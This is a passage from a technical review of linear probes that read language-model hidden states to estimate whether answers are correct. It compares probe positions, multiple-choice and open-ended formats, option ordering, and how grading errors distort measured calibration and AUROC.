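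Jafar and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their error rates indicate how large the calibration error could be. Gemma answered 93.8% of the test questions correctly in one medical collection and 28.5% in another. If a probe had the same mean score on both, its ECE would be at least 0.33 on one of them.

### Reading at the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of the two positions on the same questions in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let models answer freely and then located the exact answer tokens, the ones that determine whether the response is right, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They trained a separate linear probe for each position. The table gives the AUROC for two instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are old by present standards. Winobias tests which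 person a pronoun refers to.

| Position | TriviaQA, Mistral / Llama | Winobias, Mistral / Llama | Mathematics, Mistral / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |

Probes did best in every case when they read the exact answer. Their advantage over probes that read the end of the question was 0.06 to 0.09 on trivia and 0.20 to 0.23 on mathematics, where the model works out more of the answer as it writes. A probe that reads after the answer can still do worse than one that reads the end of the question, as happened for Mistral on TriviaQA at the last token of the response.

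Orgad and colleagues correctly argue that a question-end probe is inherently limited because it misses differences between sampled answers. This limitation can't explain these numbers, though, because their models always generated the most likely next token. Each question therefore led to only one answer, and the two probabilities in the averaging formula were equal. The gap must come from how easily a linear probe can find the relevant information at each position. With random sampling, the averaging effect would add to this gap.

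The choice among tokens near the answer may matter less for other purposes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tried the final token of the response, the token just before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer. Its findings on 12 models followed the same trends for all three.

Zhang and colleagues tracked a probe's calibration and accuracy through the reasoning of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH problems. They split each chunk of reasoning into paragraphs and labelled each paragraph by whether the next intermediate answer was right. The ECE was highest at the first paragraph, then fell sharply and reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through the chunk. The Brier score kept improving until the end. Accuracy peaked at 79%, and much of its later gain came in the last tenth of the chunk.

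We would expect this pattern from the Glasgow example. Partway through the reasoning, a probe can already give well-calibrated scores that average over the answers that might follow. As the answer takes shape, the scores can move towards 0 and 1, which lowers the Brier score without necessarily lowering the ECE.

The result covers only one model and one dataset. The first paragraph of a chunk also isn't equivalent to the end of the question, because later chunks begin after the model has produced at least one intermediate answer. The sharp early fall in ECE therefore doesn't show that question-end probes are badly calibrated, and a probe trained for that position might do better.

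### A calibrated probe that mostly reads the question

A probe placed near the answer can score well using only information about the question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gets 60 of them right, always gets 20 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 20. A probe predicts, for every answer, the fraction of the model's answers to that question that are right, which is 1, 0 or 0.5. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.976, although it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

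The within-question AUROC exposes this. It compares only right and wrong answers to the same question, and for the probe in the example it is exactly 0.5. Xi and colleagues computed it for their probe at the pre-answer position, after the written reasoning. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions per set and ten sampled answers per question. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

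| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, all answers | Questions with both right and wrong answers | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.948 | 266 | 0.743 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 0.913 | 234 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.078 | 0.177 | 0.826 | 361 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.705 | 158 | 0.561 |

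The probe's ECE on EntityQuestions is impressive because it was the same as on TriviaQA, even though accuracy was 46 percentage points lower. The probe's scores must have fallen along with the accuracy, so a large change in the base rate doesn't have to ruin calibration when the format and the kind of question stay similar. The ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA-Verified is less impressive. Only 6.6% of the answers were right, and a constant score of 0.066 would have had a Brier score of 0.062, better than the probe's 0.076.

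Across all four sets, the within-question AUROC was only 0.650, and for Ministral-3-8B it was 0.637. The overall AUROC can be much higher because only about a quarter of the questions had both right and wrong answers. For the rest, the answers were all right or all wrong, so knowing how the model does on the question is enough to tell whether an answer is right.

The probe therefore helped little in choosing between answers. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, picking the answer with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy, against 77.1% for a majority vote, although at least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions. On NQ-open, the probe did worse than the vote, at 45.8% against 49.2%. Picking the highest score may also damage calibration, because if the differences between scores for the same question are mostly noise, the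 selected score will tend to be too high.

Another experiment by Xi and colleagues suggests that these differences are noisy. They fine-tuned models to state the probe's score as their own confidence, and in one version they replaced each answer's score with the mean score of 20 answers to the same question. This discarded what the probe detected about the individual answer, but calibration improved. The average ECE on the three sets other than TriviaQA fell from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral.

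Hidden states may carry little information about the individual answer until late in the response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which option a model would choose, using hidden states from before the model stated an answer. On wrong responses, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model chose only 17.4% of the time. When two responses to the same question ended in different options, the probe favored each response's own option 54% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The probe seems to have predicted the model's usual answer to the question, even when a particular response departed from it.

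However, hidden states do carry some signal about the answer. A within-question AUROC of 0.743 on TriviaQA is well above chance, and Orgad and colleagues also found that hidden states can help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. How much of this signal a probe uses may depend on its training data. When most questions have only right or only wrong answers, a probe can do well by learning which questions the model tends to answer correctly. Bao and colleagues trained their probes on statements paired with their negations, which makes this shortcut much less useful and may be why the probes could rank right options above wrong ones for the same question.

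This weakens the theoretical advantage of reading at the answer. Whether Glasgow is the right city doesn't depend on the format, but the model's ability to answer the question does. If a probe near the answer mostly measures that ability, its scores may be too high when the options are removed, just like those of a question-end probe.

### Can a probe move from one position to the other?

None of these experiments trains a probe at the end of the question and applies it at the answer, or the reverse. Orgad and colleagues trained a new probe for each position, as did Hager and colleagues. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, all after the reasoning. The direct test appears to be missing from the literature, for both ranking and calibration.

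In the closest experiment on a frozen model, Bhandari and colleagues trained a probe on an added "True" or "False". Without that word, the probe could still rank answers by correctness only for Gemma. Probes trained at the end of the answer itself had an AUROC of 0.77 for Gemma, 0.75 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen. Llama's hidden state therefore contained plenty of information about correctness that the transferred probe could not use. Since the two positions are only a token apart, there is little reason to assume that a probe would still work when moved the longer distance from question to answer.

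P(IK) gives more encouraging but less direct evidence. Kadavath and colleagues trained it only on questions without hints, then tested it on GSM8K problems with partial worked solutions added as hints. The score rose as they revealed more of the solution. It was lower when the hint came from one of the model's own failed attempts than when it led to the right answer, although bad hints still misled the predictor somewhat. So a score learned from questions alone can respond sensibly to parts of an answer. But the hints were in the prompt, training had updated the whole language model, and the predictor estimated whether the model would go on to answer correctly, not whether a finished answer was right.

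A direct test would sample several answers to each question, train one probe at each position and apply both probes at both positions. It would need to measure both ECE and within-question AUROC, because a probe could stay calibrated at the other position and still fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Running the test with and without printed options would also separate the effect of position from that of format.

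## What do printed answer options add to what the probe reads?

Most printed options give the model new information, unlike the "Yes" and "No" lines that Bao and colleagues added to BoolQ. By the end of a multiple-choice prompt, the model's hidden states can encode how well each option fits, which one is best and which letter to write. A probe trained on such prompts may rely on these signals, which open-ended prompts lack.

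The model itself can answer much more accurately when it can compare the options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) found that showing a model all the options together, instead of scoring each one separately, can raise accuracy by as much as 35%. Some options, such as "all of the above", make no sense alone. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026), four models rated each option separately from 0 to 100. On the 78 MMLU questions with an option of this kind, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than when the models saw the whole list.

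### From an option's content to its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, traced where these signals appear in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy, each with four lettered options on separate lines. The prompt ended with `Answer: (`, so the next token was the letter. They trained linear probes on 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

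One probe reads the newline after each option and predicts whether the model treats that option as the right one. It was weak in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed strong to the end of the network. It also worked on a second task with the same layout, in which the model only has to copy a colour stated in the question. Its AUROC on that task was 1.0 in layers 12–27 of Llama and 20–35 of Qwen, but the test is easy because only the right colour appears in the question.

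Another probe uses the tokens after the list to predict which of the four options the model selects. To test whether the probe detects the option's position or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the option texts in order, then applied the probe without retraining it.

| Token | What a probe can predict there | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Newline after each option | whether the model treats this option as right | middle to last |
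| Newline after the last option | the winning option's place in the list | middle |
| End of `Answer: (` | the letter the model will write | late |

At the last newline, the probe still found the winning text but could not predict its new letter at any layer. Close to the answer, it predicted the new letter almost perfectly in late layers but no longer found the text's place in the list. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects the content of an option, then binds that content to a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) had already described how a small set of components selects and promotes the answer letter, but Wong and colleagues note that it intervened at the last token, by which time the model may already have chosen.

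### Does the model use these signals?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Wong and colleagues therefore ran the model on two versions of a prompt, with the right answer under a different letter in each, and copied part of the hidden state from the original run into the altered one. They measured the effect as

F = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_altered) / (ℓ_original − ℓ_altered)

where ℓ is the logit of the letter that was right in the original prompt. F is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original logit.

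Copying only the part of the hidden state read by the probe that predicts the winner had almost no effect at the last newline, but it raised F above 1 at the opening bracket. The winner that a probe can find right after the list therefore doesn't directly control the letter.

For the probe that judges single options, they copied one number per option, the hidden state's value along the probe's direction. Suppose white is right, and the original prompt lists (A) white and (B) grey, while the altered one lists (A) grey and (B) white. If the number means "this option is right", copying it to the same letter makes grey look right, and the model should move towards A. Copying it to the same text should change nothing, since white already has a high value. The results largely fit this prediction:

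| Number copied to | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| The same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that this number is tied to the letter. But a plain score for each option would produce much the same pattern and is the simpler explanation. Either way, the number considerably influences the answer.

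Such scores can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of ARC-Easy questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first. When the options come first, the model can't score an option for correctness while processing it, because the question comes later. Nearly the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) contributed most directly to the answer in both orders. But those heads may only carry out a final step that both orders share, and according to the post, a circuit based on option scores could use them too.

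### What an open-ended prompt lacks

None of these experiments removed the options, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. An open-ended prompt has no options for the model to score, and no list position or letter to link to the chosen answer. It still contains the question, so signals about how familiar or difficult the topic is can be present in both formats. The model may also represent an answer before it writes one, but not as "the third option".

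A correctness probe trained at the end of multiple-choice prompts could learn to use the margin by which one option beats the others. Without options, that margin doesn't exist, so the probe's score would depend on whatever the hidden state contains in that direction. Whether correctness probes use the margin is unknown. Wong and colleagues' probes predict which option the model prefers, and on questions this easy, the preferred option is usually right. Their models also answered immediately, so the two stages may look different in a model that reasons in writing first.

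*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* compares hidden states on the same 60 medical cases with and without four printed options. The options come after the case, and each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the hidden states for the case are identical in both formats. They differ at the question-end position. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into separate features, and listed the 20 most active features in each format. In two Gemma models the lists had almost nothing in common, and in Qwen3-8B they overlapped by 32%.

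Some of the loss at this position is unrelated to the answer options. The study also trained probes on these features to detect whether a case was an emergency.

| Model | Case text, with / without options | Question end, with / without options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

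The AUROC was lower at the end of the prompt by similar amounts in both formats, so information about the case became harder to find whether or not the prompt listed options. The options did change which other features were active, and a probe moved between formats would have to work despite that change.

### The same question in four orders

The order of printed options can also change while the question stays the same. Xi and colleagues varied the order to test their probe on Qwen3-14B. They used 40 knowledge subjects from MMLU, leaving out subjects that rely heavily on calculation. They trained the probe on answers to 10,235 questions, with a new random order for each sampled answer. They then asked each of 1,502 test questions in four orders, so that the right option appeared once in each position, and sampled five answers per order. As in their other experiments, the model reasoned in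 writing and the probe read the pre-answer position. They needed no grader, since a program can check the chosen option.

They also applied the probe, without retraining, to 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which have ten options each.

| Test | Score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Probe | 0.837 | 0.030 | 0.857 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
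| MMLU | Stated confidence | 0.836 | 0.085 | 0.729 | 0.130 | 0.018 |
| MMLU-Pro | Probe | 0.806 | 0.089 | 0.828 | 0.137 | 0.066 |
| MMLU-Pro | Stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.127 | 0.697 | 0.160 | 0.016 |

The probe's ECE tripled on MMLU-Pro, but accuracy was only three percentage points lower, so that drop probably explains only part of the increase. The longer option lists may contribute, for instance by lowering the accuracy of random guessing from 0.25 to 0.10, but MMLU-Pro also has different questions. The probe's scores were still useful, since their Brier score was below the 0.156 obtained by giving every answer a score equal to the overall accuracy. The stated confidence did slightly worse than this constant score.

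The last column needs some care, because scores also vary between answers to an identical prompt. Xi and colleagues subtract this noise:

σ_order = √( (1/Q) Σ_q max(Var_j(m_qj) − w_q/5, 0) )

Here Q is the number of questions, m_qj is the mean score of the five answers to question q in order j, and w_q is the variance of the scores within one order. Chance alone gives the mean of five scores a variance of w_q/5. For the probe on MMLU, the standard deviation within an order was 0.084, so chance would move the mean by about 0.038. The order of the options moved it by a further 0.051.

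The stated confidence moved much less, by 0.018, but only because it was close to 0.9 for almost every answer. A constant score would not move at all, but it would be useless. When reordering the options changes whether the model answers correctly, a good score has to change too, and a perfect one would switch between 1 and 0. Reordering often changes the answers of models that don't reason first. Hanna and Feng found that rotating the options changed GPT-4.1 mini's answer on 20% of MMLU questions and Llama-3.1-8B's on 55%.

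Hanna and Feng also tested a method in which the order of the options can't affect the choice. The model answers without seeing the options, and a program picks the option whose text is most similar to the model's answer. Accuracy fell sharply with this method.

But when the model gives the same answer in every order, its correctness doesn't change, and any change in the score is error. The 0.051 figure combines both kinds of change, so it can't show how much of the probe's sensitivity is justified.

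### Wrong in every order

To separate these cases, Xi and colleagues grouped the MMLU test questions by the model's most common answer in each order.

| Most common answer | Accuracy | Mean probe score | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all four orders | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| Depends on the order | 0.420 | 0.573 | 0.848 |
| The same wrong option in all four orders | 0.044 | 0.674 | 0.889 |

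The probe gave lower scores when the model's choice depended on the order of the options, while the stated confidence hardly changed. But when the model consistently chose the same wrong option, the probe still gave its answers an average score of 0.67, although only 4% were right. That was higher than the average for order-dependent answers, which were right ten times as often. A threshold that rejected most of the consistent errors would therefore also reject many of the order-dependent answers. The pattern also appears on the training questions that the model never answered correctly, where the mean score was 0.71.

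This would make sense if the probe partly measured how firmly the model has settled on an option. A firm choice is usually right, so firmness helps predict correctness, but a misconception can produce an equally firm choice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The probe averages 0.67 on consistent errors and 0.91 on consistent right answers, which suggests that it also uses other information.

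An ECE of 0.030 can hide such errors, as it can in a mixture of formats, because answers that have similar scores but are right more often offset them. Misconceptions also seem to be fairly rare. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model to state a confidence, and those versions together were right less than 5% of the time on 83 of the 1,502 test questions.

### Transfer between multiple-choice tests

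A probe can change the model's answers as well as score them. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) processes each option in a separate pass and averages the hidden states over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts the error in the model's probability p for that option, which is 1 − p if the option is right and −p if it is wrong. CORAL centres the predictions so that they sum to zero, adds them to the probabilities, sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

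Suppose the model gives four options the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network predicts errors of −0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. Adding these gives new probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The model's choice moves from the first option to the second, and its confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. CORAL's ECE compares this new confidence with how often the new choice is right. It measures the calibration of the steered model's answers, not of the probe's own scores, which range from −1 to 1 and aren't probabilities.

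Miao and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and the reading test RACE, then applied it without retraining to four other multiple-choice tests. They report average improvements of 14% in accuracy and 49% in ECE. The table gives the ECE before and after steering, where "before" means ordinary prompting with a few solved examples.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
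|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.086 → 0.037 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.055 |
| HellaSwag | 0.329 → 0.031 | 0.285 → 0.104 | 0.295 → 0.114 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.114 → 0.107 | 0.176 → 0.072 | 0.171 → 0.115 |
| Math-MC | 0.202 → 0.032 | 0.051 → 0.032 | 0.131 → 0.065 |

On HellaSwag, CORAL achieved the second-best improvement in ECE for DeepSeek. Miao and colleagues suggest that the learned direction applies less well there because HellaSwag's options are much longer than those in the training data. That is plausible, but these results barely support it. CORAL's ECE was 0.114, close to the best method's 0.109, and for all three models CORAL reduced ECE by a larger proportion on HellaSwag than on any other test.

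Calibration can fail to transfer even when the format stays multiple-choice. Miao and colleagues also tested the perturbation method of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, which was well calibrated on MMLU. On the four new tests, its ECE was higher than ordinary prompting's in nine of the 12 test-model combinations.

CORAL has no results for free-form answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* describes a similar approach that scores a candidate answer from the hidden state at its last token. It worked when the candidates had the same layout as the short answers used for fitting, but got worse on long answers the model had written freely. Neither case requires a printed list of options, so a missing list can't explain the decline. The paper attributes the decline to the hidden state at the last token, which differs between long responses and short answers.

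## How much of the measured gap comes from grading free answers?

A program can check a multiple-choice answer by comparing one letter with the answer key. A free answer needs a grader to decide, for example, whether "NYC" means the same as "New York City", and every grader makes mistakes. When an experiment asks the same questions in both formats, these mistakes affect only the free answers, so they can look like an effect of format even if the probe works equally well on both. This false effect can be larger than the real effect of removing the options when answers are graded by exact text matching, but is typically a few percentage points with a good judging model.

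### A calibrated probe with an imperfect grader

Suppose 60% of a model's free answers are right and a probe's mean score across all the answers is 0.60. If the grader rejects one right answer in ten and makes no other mistakes, measured accuracy is 54%. The probe then looks overconfident by 6 percentage points, although its mean score matches the true accuracy.

Graders also accept some wrong answers. If a grader rejects a share r of the right answers and accepts a share a of the wrong ones, a group of answers with true accuracy t has a measured accuracy of

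m = (1 − r)·t + a·(1 − t)

With r = 0.10 and a = 0.15, the errors cancel in the example, because the grader wrongly rejects 6 answers in 100 and wrongly accepts another 6. They don't cancel among answers with similar scores:

| Probe's score | Share of answers | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| Mean 0.6 | 100% | 0.600 | 0.600 |

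The true ECE is 0, but the measured ECE is 0.075, and the measured AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.73. The probe looks overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones. Recalibrating it on these labels would make its correct scores worse.

When r = 0 and a = 1/k, this is the formula for blind guessing among k options, because a lucky guess affects the labels the same way as a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

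Grading errors can change measured accuracy and ECE by no more than the share of answers on which the grader and a person disagree. If they disagree on 5% of answers, accuracy can be off by at most 5 percentage points and ECE by at most 0.05.

### When exact matching picks the wrong scores

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that grading errors can reverse a comparison. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, answered questions from three factual datasets and stated a probability that each answer was right. The researchers fitted several alternatives to this raw confidence, including a constant, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. For each model and dataset, they chose the option with the lowest Brier score, with raw confidence among the candidates. They used exact-match labels to fit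 and choose, then had people grade the held-out answers.

People judged 115 of 141 answers right. Exact matching rejected 48 of those and accepted none of the wrong answers, so it put accuracy at 48% instead of the 82% given by the human labels. A probe that was perfectly calibrated on the human labels would have had an ECE of at least 0.34 when graded by exact matching.

The table gives the Brier score of the chosen scores minus that of the raw confidence, with 95% intervals for the human labels. Negative values mean the chosen scores did better.

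| Held-out answers | Exact-match labels | Human labels | Human labels, refusals count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 141 answers | −0.239 | +0.103 (0.033 to 0.166) | +0.134 (0.071 to 0.192) |
| New questions, 144 answers | −0.121 | +0.017 (−0.031 to 0.060) | +0.051 (0.010 to 0.089) |

In the first study, the scores that looked much better under exact matching were worse under human labels. With a threshold of 0.8, a user relying on these scores would have accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 than with the raw confidence, while rejecting only 8 more wrong ones.

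The result on new questions is in the same direction but less clear, because the difference is small and its interval excludes zero only if refusals count as wrong. All four kinds of score were also close under human labels, with Brier scores from 0.116 to 0.135, so choosing the wrong one raised the Brier score by at most 0.019.

The way a grading error affects such a comparison is exact, however. If a grader gives an answer the label s instead of the correct label Y, the difference in squared error between two probabilities p₁ and p₂ changes by

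−2(p₁ − p₂)(s − Y)

Exact matching marked one right answer as wrong. The raw confidence for that answer was 1.00, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.72. Under the wrong label, the squared error is 1 for the raw confidence and 0.52 for isotonic regression, so isotonic regression scores better. Correcting the label changes the errors to 0 and 0.08, and the raw confidence then scores better. Each right answer that a grader rejects shifts the comparison towards the method that gave it the lower probability.

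This formula holds for any two probabilities, so it applies to both probes and stated confidence. Probes may be more affected by the problem because their training labels usually come from a grader. A probe trained on exact-match labels learns to predict exact matches, and it scores better for doing so when the test uses the same labels.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the effect of a stricter grader depends on whether the confidence scores were too high or too low. It compares stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens across 15 model-dataset combinations. Its default grading rule accepts an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it, so exact matching lowers measured accuracy.

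When the token probability was measured after the bare question, it was usually below accuracy, while the stated confidence was above it. Exact matching therefore made the token probability look better calibrated and the stated confidence look worse. The difference between their ECEs shifted in favour of the token probability in all 15 combinations, by 0.181 on average. When the token probability was measured in the prompt that had produced the answer, both scores were too high, and the difference shifted by only 0.005.

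A strict grader can therefore hide underconfidence. In the example with 60% right answers, a probe with a mean score of 0.54 would match the measured accuracy exactly. The matching rule had less effect on ranking, changing the difference in AUROC by about 0.03 for both prompts.

### How accurate are judging models?

Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 of Qwen3-8B's answers from each of three datasets and compared the person's verdicts with those of three automatic graders. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. AlignScore is a trained model that scores whether two texts agree factually. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the third grader, is a general language model. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the person.

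| Grader | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On the SciQ sample, grading errors could change a probe's ECE by up to 0.45 when ROUGE-L grades the answers, but by no more than 0.06 when the judging model does. Even 0.06 matters, because removing the answer options can change accuracy by a similar amount.

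A judge that works on short answers can fail on longer ones. Srey and colleagues tested Gemini on 104 claims from longer texts about books, and it labelled every claim true, so they used GPT-5.4 Mini to grade the long texts.

Kapoor and colleagues checked an older judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on questions from five MMLU subjects, asked without answer options. They graded a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's answers themselves and compared the resulting accuracy with three automatic estimates. Searching each answer for the reference text gave an estimate that was off by 16.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.5 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error ranged from 2.3 points in philosophy to 14.8 in anatomy and mathematics. They used it for their main experiments because it was faster and cheaper.

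These figures compare total accuracy in each subject, so wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can cancel out, and the share of misgraded answers may be higher. In the transfer experiment, both estimators were scored against the same labels on free answers, so the difference between their ECEs is more reliable than either ECE alone. But the estimator trained on free answers also learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels and may have learned some of its errors.

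Feng and colleagues measured separately how often graders rejected right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, using answers from five question-answering systems. Two people labelled 400 of the answers by looking up the facts, and a third settled disagreements. The last two columns of the table apply these error rates to the example above, in which the probe is perfectly calibrated and 60% of answers are right. For graders that give partial credit, the rates are the average credit wrongly withheld or given.

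| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Measured accuracy in the example | Measured ECE in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% | 11% | 0.49 |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% | 45% | 0.15 |
| BEM, a trained model of answer equivalence | 15% | 40% | 67% | 0.16 |
| Language model that sees only the references | 20% | 3% | 49% | 0.11 |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% | 58% | 0.05 |

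BEM's errors partly cancel in the accuracy estimate, which is only 7 percentage points too high, but the measured ECE is 0.16. The rejection rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers drew about half the sample from answers that earlier reference-based grading had marked wrong.

FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own grader, accepts answers that match a reference and checks the rest against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. This helps when the references are incomplete or out of date. For example, the reference answer for the largest city in Ohio was Cleveland, so the reference-only judge rejected the correct answer, Columbus. FactForm's advantage depends partly on the model it uses. With GPT-6.1 Terra, its average error was no lower than that of the reference-only judges on the answers they all scored.

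An outdated answer key can also cause grading errors in multiple choice. If the key lists Cleveland, the program will mark Columbus wrong in both formats. Correcting such errors only for free answers would create a new difference between the formats, so both need the same corrected key.

### Errors in the labels a probe learns from

Srey and colleagues also trained probes on labels from each of their three graders and tested them all on the judging model's labels. Probes trained on the judging model's labels consistently had the highest AUROC, partly because their training and test labels came from the same grader. But the judging model's labels also matched the person's more often than the other graders' labels did, especially on SciQ, so better labels probably explain part of the gain.

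*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that noisy training labels made supervised detectors worse, and that using a language model to label the test data made detectors based on language models look better than they were.

Grading errors in the training labels can bias a probe's scores without showing up in a test on the same format. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. A probe that fits this grader's labels perfectly gives a score of 0.81 to free answers that are right 90% of the time, and its ECE is zero on free answers graded the same way. If it also gave 0.81 to multiple-choice answers that were right 90% of the time, it would look underconfident by 9 points, because a program that checks the letters exactly doesn't reject right answers.

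Conversely, a probe trained on multiple-choice answers would look overconfident on strictly graded free answers. Removing the options also tends to make such a probe overconfident, so strict grading can exaggerate a real effect.

Grading errors can also change which probe or other confidence measure ranks answers best. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that errors unrelated to the scores pull AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any method. Errors correlated with the scores can favour one method. For example, a common version of ROUGE-L favours short answers, and some confidence measures give short answers higher scores. The measure and the grader then agree more often, even when both are wrong. The relative performance of trained probes varied widely across the seven graders tested. Answer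 length can't cause this bias when every multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

The prompt can also affect grading errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Eigenscore, which estimates uncertainty from the hidden states of several sampled answers. For Mistral 7B, its average AUROC on three datasets was 0.817 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.656 with labels from a judging model, a difference of 0.161. Adding five solved examples to the prompt reduced the difference to 0.066. The paper suggests that the examples made the model's answers look more like the reference answers. Using examples in open-ended prompts may therefore improve a study's labels as well as change the hidden states.

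### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison must use the same questions in both formats, and people must check a random sample of the free answers without seeing the probe's scores. Checking only cases where two graders disagree would exaggerate the error rates.

Even a small audit of the grading can change the results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), correcting exact-match errors, such as marking "Hazell" wrong when the expected answer was "James Hazell", raised measured accuracy by 4 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet. It also substantially improved both models' measured calibration. But if a grader rejects 10% of right answers, people need to check about 400 right answers to estimate that rate to within about 3 points.

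The study should report r and a separately for each format. If they are the same at every score, the true accuracy of a group of answers is

t = (m − a)/(1 − r − a)

In the earlier example, this correction turns the measured accuracies of 0.825 and 0.375 back into 0.90 and 0.30. If the grader makes more mistakes on answers with high or low scores, each score group needs its own error rates. The checks by Kapoor and colleagues and by Srey and colleagues report overall differences or agreement, so they don't provide the two error rates the correction needs.

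Refusals should also be treated the same way in both formats. Feng and colleagues' open-ended prompt let the model reply "I don't know", and 37 of the 180 held-out answers in their first study were refusals. Accuracy was 82% with refusals excluded and 65% with them counted as wrong. If the multiple-choice prompt requires the model to choose a letter, this 17-point difference could look like an effect of format even with a perfect grader.

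## Can a probe's probabilities be repaired for a new format?

A probe can still rank answers well on new questions while its probabilities become badly wrong. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA answers and applied it, unchanged, to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The AUROC was still 0.864, but the ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.398. About 73% of the TriviaQA answers were right, compared with 94.4% of the MATH-500 answers that the probe scored. Both datasets use open-ended questions, so the loss of calibration comes from a change of subject and difficulty rather than format.

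Without a repair, the probe's scores on MATH-500 are worse than a constant score. Giving every answer 0.944 would produce a Brier score of 0.053, while the probe's was 0.236. The confidence the model stated in words had an ECE of only 0.045 on the same answers, mainly because nearly all of them were right. The probe ranks the answers better than this stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.638, so the probe could be more useful if its scores can be corrected.

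### Correcting for a new base rate

The simplest repair uses only the accuracy on the old and new questions. If π is the base rate and h the hidden state, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | h) / P(wrong | h) = π/(1 − π) · P(h | right) / P(h | wrong)

The correction assumes that right answers keep their typical hidden states, and so do wrong ones. Then only the factor π/(1 − π) changes, and a new base rate π′ multiplies the odds of every score by

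[π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

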